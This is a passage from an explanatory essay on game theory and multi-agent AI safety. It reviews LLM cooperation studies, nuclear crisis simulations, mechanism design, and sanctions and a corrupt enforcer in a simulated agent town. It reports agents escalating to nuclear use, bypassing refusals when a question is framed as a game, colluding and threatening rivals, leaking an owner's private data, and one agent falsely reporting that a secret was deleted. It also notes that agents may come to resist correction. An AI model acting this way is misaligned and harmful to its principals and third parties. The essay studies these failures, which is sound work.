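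Later evidence does not show a general decline in cooperation. De Melo and colleagues compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous or exploitative programmed partners. The older models cooperated in 43 to 57% of rounds and the newer ones in 52 to 57%. The newer models distinguished sharply between partners, cooperating 91% of the time with the generous ones and 18% with the exploitative ones.

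In another game from the same study, cooperating is best for a player whatever its partner does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. Some apparent generosity or selfishness in older models may therefore be a failure to understand the game.

De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that we can't attribute these differences to reasoning alone, because the newer models also differ in size and training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones didn't in the main runs.

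The two sets of results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model pursue its own score. In the public goods game, an agent loses about three-quarters of every token it contributes, and it can't use contributions to reward a particular partner. But in a long game with a partner that returns cooperation, even a selfish player benefits from cooperating until near the end. If so, reasoning should reduce cooperation mostly where cooperating doesn't improve the model's own score.

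Whether more capable models do better also depends on whether the aim is to win or to reach a good joint outcome. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on two-player, zero-sum betting games. The leading models clearly beat older and open ones, and in games with a known solution they matched the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. But playing well for oneself doesn't ensure a good joint outcome, and Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between capability and success in their benchmark. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 72%, ahead of GPT-5.2's 63%.

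The small model's score probably doesn't reflect good judgement. It correctly identified the game a scenario described only 11% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. Given only payoff tables, it reached the equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma but failed every No Conflict game. Always choosing the same option, regardless of the payoffs, would explain both results.

### Simulated military crises

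Crisis simulations offer many more options than the two-by-two games, and the danger can build over many turns. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

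Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

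At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents worsened actions that were already extreme. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

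GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, its highest level of escalation had a median of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won 75% of the games with a deadline. A player that is about to lose has little reason to hold back on the last turn, because nobody can retaliate afterward. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Also, 21 games are too few to measure such differences precisely.

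Payne offers two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have made models unwilling to give in, or they may believe that any concession would ruin their reputation. The set-up may also have discouraged concessions, because every game ended with a winner and a model that treats a crisis as a contest has no reason to surrender. In *GT-HarmBench*, the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both sides the best joint advice in 90% of Chicken scenarios, which are also about brinkmanship. The model version is different, but so is the task, since a minister in those scenarios wants to avoid a disaster more than to beat the other side.

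Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study took part once the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game. Payne's results are therefore most relevant to officials who use language models in war games, and are weaker evidence of what the same models would advise in a real crisis.

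## Can changing the rules prevent the bad outcomes?

How a language model plays a game depends on its training and on the wording of the question. A company usually can't control either for the outside agents that its own agents meet, but it may be able to change the rules of the game. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead self-interested players to it. The priority rule for two cars in a narrow street is a small example.

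### A penalty for defecting

Suppose the two platforms from the prisoner's dilemma face a fine *f* for loosening their rules:

| | Column platform restricts | Column platform loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Row platform restricts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *f* |
| Row platform loosens | 5 − *f*, 0 | 1 − *f*, 1 − *f* |

If the other platform restricts, restricting is the best reply when 3 is more than 5 − *f*, so the fine has to be larger than 2. If the other platform loosens, restricting is the best reply when the fine is larger than 1. A fine of 3 therefore makes restricting the dominant strategy, so both platforms restrict and neither pays the fine.

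A fine smaller than 2 may not be enough. With a fine of 1.5, the game becomes Chicken, in which each platform wants to be the only one that loosens. With a fine of 0.5, it is still a prisoner's dilemma, and both platforms loosen, pay the fine and end up with 0.5 each. If the enforcer catches only a third of violations, the fine has to be more than 6 to have the same effect as a fine of more than 2 that is always imposed.

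The platforms could also agree to pay the fine to each other. If only one loosens, it pays the other 3 and ends up with 2, while the other gets 3. If both loosen, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Restricting is again the dominant strategy, and any fines stay between the two platforms.

The table leaves out whoever sets and collects the fine. That enforcer has to know roughly how much the platforms gain by loosening and be able to see what they do. If the members of a group have to punish one another and punishing takes effort, each would rather leave it to the rest, which is another social dilemma. An outside enforcer avoids this problem, but it is also a player and has its own payoffs.

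### Five mechanisms in one trial

Cobben and colleagues tested five mechanisms by adding a few sentences to each of their 1,535 scenarios. They tried four styles of wording, from formal to moralising, on six models. As before, each model advised both sides separately. This is what the added sentences told each side:

| Mechanism | Content of the added sentences |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will cooperate |
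| Contract | The other side has legally bound itself to cooperate |
| Mediator | A respected, independent mediator recommends that you cooperate |
| Penalty | Both sides have signed a contract, and you will pay heavily if you don't cooperate |
| Payment | The other side will pay you if you cooperate |

(Here "cooperate" stands for the side's part in a good joint outcome, such as giving way in Chicken.)

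Without a mechanism, the six models reached the highest total payoff in 62% of scenarios. All five mechanisms raised this figure on average, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (the mediator). But in Chicken, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%.

The wording of the prompts explains the crashes. Each model learned from a contract or message only what the other side would do. In Chicken, the best reply to a player who is sure to give way is to press on, and the models often recommended this to both sides. If both sides had been bound to give way, neither could have pressed on without breaking its contract, but neither side was told it had signed one. The result therefore shows a risk of promises that only one side knows about, and is little evidence about contracts that both sides have read.

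The same information doesn't help a selfish player escape a prisoner's dilemma either, since loosening is still the best reply to a platform that is bound to restrict. It should help in the Stag Hunt, where the players mainly need reassurance about each other. This may be why contracts raised the share of outcomes that were equilibria by 10 points, but raised the share with the highest total payoff by only 3 points.

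The other three mechanisms addressed the model's own choice. Penalties and payments gave it a reason to cooperate, but the mediator only gave advice. Advice doesn't change the payoffs, so a purely selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore it. The large gain from mediation suggests that the models tend to follow advice from a source described as respected and impartial. A dishonest mediator might influence them just as easily, but the researchers didn't test this.

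### Mediators that act and contracts that pay

Tewolde and colleagues gave their mediators more power. In their test, a player can hand its decision over to a mediator, which then plays on its behalf by a rule that everyone has seen. For the two platforms, the rule could be to restrict for both if both delegate, and to loosen on behalf of a platform that delegates alone. One platform's payoffs are then:

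| This platform's choice | Other delegates | Other restricts by itself | Other loosens by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Restrict | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Loosen | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other platform delegates too. The mediator works without fines because it prevents anyone from exploiting a platform that delegates.

A contract in this test set payments between players based on what each did, like the fine that the platforms paid each other. It took effect only if all the players accepted it. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied.

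Across four social dilemmas, contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation and mediators 70%, compared with 59% for repetition, at most 32% for reputation and 7% with no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can in principle support full cooperation between self-interested players, so the differences must come from how well the models used each one. One good proposal was often enough, and in most of the games at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90% of the time. But GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which lowered the average for mediators.

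Contracts did worst in one trial and best in the other because the two trials defined "contract" differently. In Cobben and colleagues' trial, a contract bound the other side, while in this one it changed the payoffs of everyone who had accepted it.

The researchers also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model scores best. Without a mechanism, this switching drove out the few cooperative agents, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average gain rose to 99% or more, because models that failed to cooperate then scored worse. This is encouraging, since competition between models is often a reason to expect less cooperation.

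The gains from contracts were unevenly shared. On a scale where 1 is what a player gets if everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 when it answered without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". The mechanisms also left the bad equilibrium in place. If everyone expects everyone else to defect and reject any contract, nobody gains by behaving differently. The test's software also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, which real enforcers can't do.

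### Institutions for agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose treating alignment as a problem of mechanism design. They argue that training may leave an agent with goals its developers didn't intend, and that a capable agent can hide them during tests. They conclude that developers should also shape the setting in which agents work, so that following the rules is an agent's best response whatever it learned in training. Their plan is a "governance graph" that specifies who may do what, what others can observe, what an agent loses by taking each action, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. People and other agents monitor behaviour and hand out rewards and sanctions.

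A designer has to know an agent's payoffs to set a sanction that works. A fine of 3 stops a platform that gains 2 by loosening, but it does not deter an agent whose hidden goal makes loosening worth 50. Sanctions also fail if the agent can deceive whoever is monitoring it. *Institutional AI* is mainly a theoretical paper, and a companion paper applies the idea to agents that collude in a simulated market.

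The November 2026 study *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin) shows how sanctions can fail. The researchers built a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk, vote and pass laws, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. The researchers modelled the town on an earlier simulation in which all ten Grok agents had died within four simulated days. Over 79 runs, they compared preventing crimes with punishing them.

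In the prevention runs, software blocked every attempt to use the four crime tools, so no crimes occurred. Agents still made 124 attempts in the first two studies, 109 of them by an agent called Anchor.

A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender was punished with a loss of influence, which determined its pay. At first, agents could file reports only at the police station. They seldom went there, and there were more crimes (267 and 260 in the two versions) than with no enforcement (191). When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. With witnesses as the only evidence, 42% of reports were proven and there were 154 crimes, compared with 92% and 118 crimes when there was a signed record of every action.

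Punished agents hardly changed their behaviour. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Part of the reason may be that agents gained more from crime than they could expect to lose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, while a proven report took away 210. With one crime in three reported, the average loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. The penalty would have had to be about 240 points to outweigh the gain, or about 500 if reports were proven at the lower rate found with witnesses.

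A larger penalty might still not have stopped Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to stir up conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Crime also didn't clearly fall when the researchers removed the effects of influence. Anchor seems to have had a payoff that the penalties didn't reduce, which is the difficulty with *Institutional AI*. But one agent prompted to cause trouble is weak evidence about agents in general, and the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was more certain (11 instead of 28).

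Prevention works whatever an agent wants, but someone has to list the forbidden actions in advance. In one run, the software limited the number of crimes of each type, and agents that had used up their quota of intimidation moved on to punching. Misleading messages are also much harder to block than a tool called "punch" when agents are allowed to send messages.

Even without a general list of harms, rules can remove opportunities to cheat. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe another team's experiment with a market of 18 agents, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

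### When the enforcer cheats

In the earlier studies, the town had one honest referee. In the last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation run the system that refused crimes and judged reports. When it ran the system honestly, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to allow crimes by its own agents, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organisations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of the false reports it filed.

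The alternative was a record that every organisation kept and checked for itself. An action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it, and a conviction required the agreement of every organisation except the accused's. With this record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

The researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. The cheating organisation also never tried the obvious move of refusing its rivals' legitimate actions until they gave it something in return. It could have done this because each action had to be accepted by every other organisation. Sharing control prevents one party from abusing the rules, but it can also let any party block legitimate actions.

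The agents did little to protect themselves. Agents in the honest organisations kept filing complaints with the corrupt host and never proposed expelling its agents, although the town's rules allowed it. So people who deploy agents under someone else's rules can't rely on the agents to object when the rules are unfair.

### Who can change the rules?

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

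| Tier | Example | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A company's own help-desk agents | The company, for every agent |
| Federated governance | Competing sellers' agents in an online marketplace | The participants by agreement, or the marketplace |
| Open environment | An agent dealing with unknown agents on the internet | Each organisation for its own agents only |

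When all the agents have a single owner, many of the problems in this section have simple solutions. If a team of agents keeps using up a company's daily allowance for an online service, the company can give each agent a quota. It can also see all the logs and switch any agent off. But a company can leave this single-owner tier without noticing. If it built a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company controls only one of the two agents.

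In the second tier, an organisation that limits its agents' use of a shared resource will lose out to others that don't, so the limits have to come from the common rules. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas or prices for shared resources, binding digital contracts, records of past conduct, and automatic pauses when total use gets too high. They recommend keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't stay just below it. The participants also need to agree on a way to settle disputes, but people settle disputes at human speed, and the agents may have moved on by then.

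In the third tier, nobody can fine or exclude an agent everywhere. An organisation can restrict what its own agent can do, treat every stranger as a possible attacker, and join voluntary standards. Reputation would help, but only if agents keep the same identity. A platform that loosens first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gains 2 points, and if it can return under a new name that everyone trusts, it avoids the punishment. To remove this temptation, an agent would have to lose more than 2 points whenever it took a new name, and honest newcomers would lose those points too.

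One operator can also run many identities and have them praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Payment companies have solved part of the problem. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian shops and banks recognise when an AI agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase. This identifies agents to the members of one payment network, which is closer to the second tier than to the third.

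### Tools that also serve collusion

A mechanism works for any group that can use it. If "restrict" means keeping prices high and "loosen" means undercutting, as in the earlier example of two sellers, a fine of 3 for loosening enforces a cartel. So does a mediator that sets the high price on behalf of every seller who delegates to it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude at other people's expense.

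Whoever sets the rules could allow some agreements and forbid others, for instance by enforcing delivery contracts but not minimum prices. But the rule-maker needs a reason to care about customers. Sellers profit from collusion, and so does a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale. Reid and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to adopt controls against collusion voluntarily, so the common rules should require them. One such control limits agents to exchanging structured forms instead of free text, which gives them fewer ways to make secret agreements. It would also make misunderstandings harder to resolve, and agents working on the same program already struggle to resolve them in free text.

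Developers face the same trade-off when they train agents. Training them to work for a coordinating agent may encourage collusion. According to Anderson, rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team may lead agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Anderson also describes how training agents to compete may teach them to exploit one another.

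Training agents to resist exploitation may have harmful side effects, as with the Claude models that threatened rivals and formed cartels in the vending machine test. Anderson adds that an agent trained to resist pressure from other agents may hold its current goal more firmly in general, including when its principal tries to correct it.

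## Where does the game-theoretic framing fall short?

In most real cases nobody has measured what an agent gains by breaking a rule, so an analyst who wants to set a fine has to guess the payoffs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that modellers always have to choose payoffs, and that it is very hard to find one set of numbers that works across many studies. The paper compares such numbers to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to make an Earth-centred model fit the motions of the planets.

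### When the payoffs are a guess

A wrong guess can reverse the advice. Suppose one of the two platforms is considering a binding public promise to restrict, made before its rival chooses. As before, each platform gets 3 if both restrict, and a platform that restricts alone gets 0. The other two payoffs are uncertain:

| Game | Loosening alone | Both loosen | Rival's best reply to the promise | Result for the promising platform |
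|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 | Loosen | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 1 | Restrict | 3 |
| Chicken | 5 | −1 | Loosen | 0 |

The promise secures the best joint outcome in the Stag Hunt but leaves the platform a point worse off in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, it prevents a clash but gives the rival its favourite outcome. Doubt about which game applies is common. The language model that sorted AI risks into games matched each strategic risk to three games on average.

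But the analyst rarely needs every number. In this table the promise works whenever loosening alone is worth less than 3, so the platform only needs to find out whether its rival would gain by breaking an agreement that both were keeping. If it can't find out, it can look for a measure that works in all three games, such as a contract that binds both platforms to restrict, which gives each of them 3 in every row.

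### Does the theory rule anything out?

The folk theorem implies that high and low prices can both be equilibria of the same repeated game, so game theory doesn't explain why one occurs rather than the other.

The theory does rule out some outcomes. No equilibrium of the platforms' repeated game gives a platform an average payoff below 1, which it can secure by loosening. The theory also predicts how behaviour should change with the conditions, and those predictions can fail. The Q-learning sellers mostly stopped colluding when they gave less weight to future profits, as predicted, but GPT-4 sellers told to prefer earlier profit charged the same prices as before, which the theory does not predict.

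Having many equilibria is mainly a problem for forecasting. A safety tester can instead use game theory to list the ways in which obedient agents could reach a bad outcome, and then test for them. The tester doesn't need to predict which one will happen, so additional equilibria just make the list longer. However, the list doesn't show how likely each failure is, and it includes only the failures that incentives can produce.

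### Do language models have preferences?

Payoffs represent a stable ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking, and might pay $1 for each of three swaps, only to end up with the item they started with and $3 less. Language models may also lack a stable ranking, since some recommend restraint when a game is presented as a story but defect when the same game is presented as a table.

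*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a similar inconsistency in a live study. Its AI agents, which ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. An agent called Jarvis refused to give an outsider the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but when the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included. An agent that placed a fixed value on its owner's privacy would not have given both answers, unless it failed to notice what the email contained.

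People's choices also shift with wording, but game theory has still been useful for studying them. And an analyst can use the principal's payoffs instead of the AI system's. Jarvis's owner, for example, loses just as much from the leak no matter how the outsider phrased the request.

The analyst can then measure the model's behaviour. Suppose an agent joins a Stag Hunt 95% of the time with one wording and 15% with another. A partner who thinks the two wordings equally likely should expect it to join 55% of the time. That is below the 60% needed to make joining worthwhile with the original payoffs, so the partner should take the safe option. This calculation doesn't assume that the agent has preferences. But nobody could have derived these rates from the payoffs, so testers have to try many wordings.

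### Failures without a clash of incentives

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 started when a group of mutual funds decided to protect its shares against a fall in the market. It used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of US shares. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the official report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes.

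High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another, which raised the volume. The higher volume caused the program to sell more, CNNMoney (2010) reported.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can keep growing. Suppose other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. The program then adds 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume. If *k* is 5, it adds 45%, and the total settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.45), or about 18,200 contracts a minute. If *k* is 12, it adds 108%, so the volume keeps rising and the program sells faster and faster.

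In the real market, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and waiting buy orders fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price stabilised and had almost recovered within about 25 minutes.

The seller gained nothing from driving down the price of what it was selling, and the pause helped without changing anyone's goals. A payoff table would therefore have been a poor guide to both the failure and the remedy.

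Incentives do help explain why the market was so fragile. Using records of every account that traded the contracts, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally absorb sudden sales never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while 75,000 were on offer. They cite an equilibrium model by Huang and Wang in which it is costly to be in the market all the time, so such traders choose to take on little risk. In that model, a burst of selling can cause a crash without any bad news.

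Another equilibrium model, by Weill, implies that these traders don't add to their holdings while the price is falling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they did, so equilibrium models can at least make predictions specific enough to test. But neither model explains why anyone would write a selling rule that ignored the price.

In a smaller failure reported by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its owner's mail program instead, lost access to its mail, and reported that the secret was gone, though the email was still on the provider's server. Ash had to choose between an outsider's request and its owner's interests, but the reset served neither. A better understanding of the software would have prevented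 the damage.

Game theory fits other cases in the study better. One outsider told two agents to keep answering each other's messages, which they did for about an hour. The outsider only had to write a few words, while the owners paid for the computing, so an attacker would have an obvious incentive to do this. The study was meant to show that such failures exist, and it doesn't estimate how often they occur. The researchers also ignored the software's advice against letting outsiders use an agent.

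Agents can also fail because they draw the wrong conclusions from what others tell them. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripts whose reports overlapped, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable, but it could notice when one scout contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

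The lying scout had no goal, and the model's only goal was to be right, so the model failed at inference. Game theory becomes useful once the liar chooses when to lie. Suppose a source gains $1 from each small lie and $20 from one large lie, and the agent ignores it after catching it in a lie once. If small lies are likely to be caught, the source does best to tell the truth until the large lie is available. This kind of liar would be harder to detect than Anthropic's script, which produced evidence of its lying along the way.

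### When the set of players changes

A payoff table has a fixed number of players, but AI agents are easy to copy. Suppose four companies have one agent each, and an online service divides $120 of free computing equally among all agents. Each company gets $30. If one company runs three copies of its agent instead of one, there are six agents, and that company gets $60 while the others get $20 each. If all four do the same, each company gets $30 again but has to pay to run the extra copies.

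This is another social dilemma, and game theory can model it by treating the companies as the players and copying as one of their moves. Deciding who the player is becomes harder when the copies aren't acting for any principal, or when copies with different memories start pursuing different goals.

An agent may even be wrong about how many players there are. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to work out what had happened.

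Agents may also merge, in the sense that a group comes to behave like a single agent. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of this possibility speculative, partly because it is hard to tell when it has happened. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a test. They divide what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

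total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Information is redundant if either of two sources provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each see a different coin and must say whether the coins match. Alone, each can only guess, but together they know the answer, so all the information is synergistic. If both had seen the answer, it would all be redundant. Riedl and Rosas argue that a group has abilities of its own only if it carries synergistic information about the task, and perfectly synchronised copies add only redundancy.

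The test is a minimum requirement. The two agents with the coins pass it, but nobody would say they form a larger agent with its own goals.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied such measures to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to a total that is too low by raising their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so they need to behave differently from one another.

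Riedl found synergy even in groups with plain instructions. When the agents also had distinct personalities and were told to think about what the others might do, their guesses became much more closely tied to the group's next result. Groups did better when their members pursued the same aim and also took complementary roles. A prompt can therefore affect whether ten agents are better modelled as ten players or as one. But all ten had the same goal from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that agents working for rivals would act as a single player.

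### Does calling something a game make players more selfish?

In an experiment published in 2004, Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with the same payoffs. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when it was called the "Community Game", and about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

Both versions were games, so the result shows the effect of a name, not of the word "game". The name may have changed what people expected of each other without making them greedier, but either way, a description can change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. The same may be true of language models, since adding payoffs to a story made them less likely to choose what was best for both sides, and of executives who keep hearing that they are in a race.

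An analyst can avoid some of this by working out the payoffs privately and leaving them out of the agents' instructions. That is harder when the analysis is public advice to governments or companies. But a public analysis can also have the opposite effect, by showing two rivals that they are in a Stag Hunt and would both gain from mutual restraint.

### Systems that never settle

Researchers who study complex systems treat the agents' strategies as variables that affect one another over time, like the populations of foxes and rabbits in a forest. Hammond and colleagues describe possible results besides equilibrium, including endless cycles, chaos (where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome) and sudden shifts after a small change in conditions.

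This approach can explain why agents fail to reach a game-theoretic solution. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paes Leme and colleagues in which automatic bidders still did not settle on bidding their true values. They also report that chaotic behavior can become typical in simple learning models as the number of agents grows, though they knew of no case among the most advanced AI systems.

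*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) uses a simulated market to study how losses spread among funds that own the same assets. The trading programs were tuned until the market produced flash crashes, so the simulation can help explain how a crash spreads, but not how often one will start.

Simulations in which agents follow fixed habits are weakest when a new rule gives those agents a reason to change their behaviour. If an exchange announced that it would halt trading whenever prices fell by 5%, some traders might hurry to sell once prices had fallen by 4%. Such a simulation would miss this response, which a game theorist would look for first.

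### Strategies that spread by copying

Evolutionary game theory still uses payoffs but doesn't assume that anyone reasons about them. Strategies that earn high payoffs become more common because agents imitate them or users and developers switch to them.

This helps explain which of several equilibria a population reaches. In a large population playing the Stag Hunt with the original payoffs, the outcome depends on how many agents join the joint project at the start. If 65% join, which is above the 60% threshold, joining spreads until everyone does it, but if only 55% join, it dies out.

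The model works best when change is gradual, but AI agents may change suddenly. Suppose 65% of agents join, and then a developer's update makes a group of joiners, 20% of the whole population, choose the safe option instead. The share that joins falls to 45% overnight, and cooperation collapses. Results also depend on how fast successful strategies spread. According to Hammond and colleagues, researchers can measure this speed, but a figure from one population may not apply to another. A strategy nobody has tried can't spread, so these models may miss a new kind of attack that a reasoning agent could invent.

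### Doing what is appropriate

Leibo and colleagues propose a theory without payoffs, in which people act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They answer by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text. For example, people lower their voices indoors without weighing costs and benefits. Norms are the patterns that a community upholds among strangers by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of the rest.

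This account explains the effect of wording more simply than payoffs do. The names "Wall Street" and "Community" suggest different situations, which call for different behaviour. A story and a bare table may likewise suggest different situations to a language model. The theory also covers where preferences come from. In one of the paper's examples, someone comes to prefer Mongolian folk music because they remember listening to it happily, whereas in a payoff table the preference would be a given.

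Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, also treats AI agents as members of society, and separates behaviour that breaks expectations from behaviour that breaks the law. Two agents that distort prices legally would still break expectations. A payoff table doesn't show this distinction unless someone adds a penalty.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that their theory is simpler than game theory because the modeller doesn't have to invent payoffs, but they don't claim that it fits the facts better. The modeller still has to decide what the agent remembers and how it understands the situation. They also show that a good enough pattern-completer can imitate any payoff-maximiser if its memory contains the instruction to maximise. Their theory can therefore accommodate at least as many kinds of behaviour as game theory, so it is open to the same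 complaint that it rules out too little.

The theory is also less useful for predicting when a norm will break. If the two platforms restrict because respectable companies do, the theory explains why each gives up the 2 points it could gain by loosening. But a regulator can't use it to predict whether they would still restrict if the gain were 20 points.
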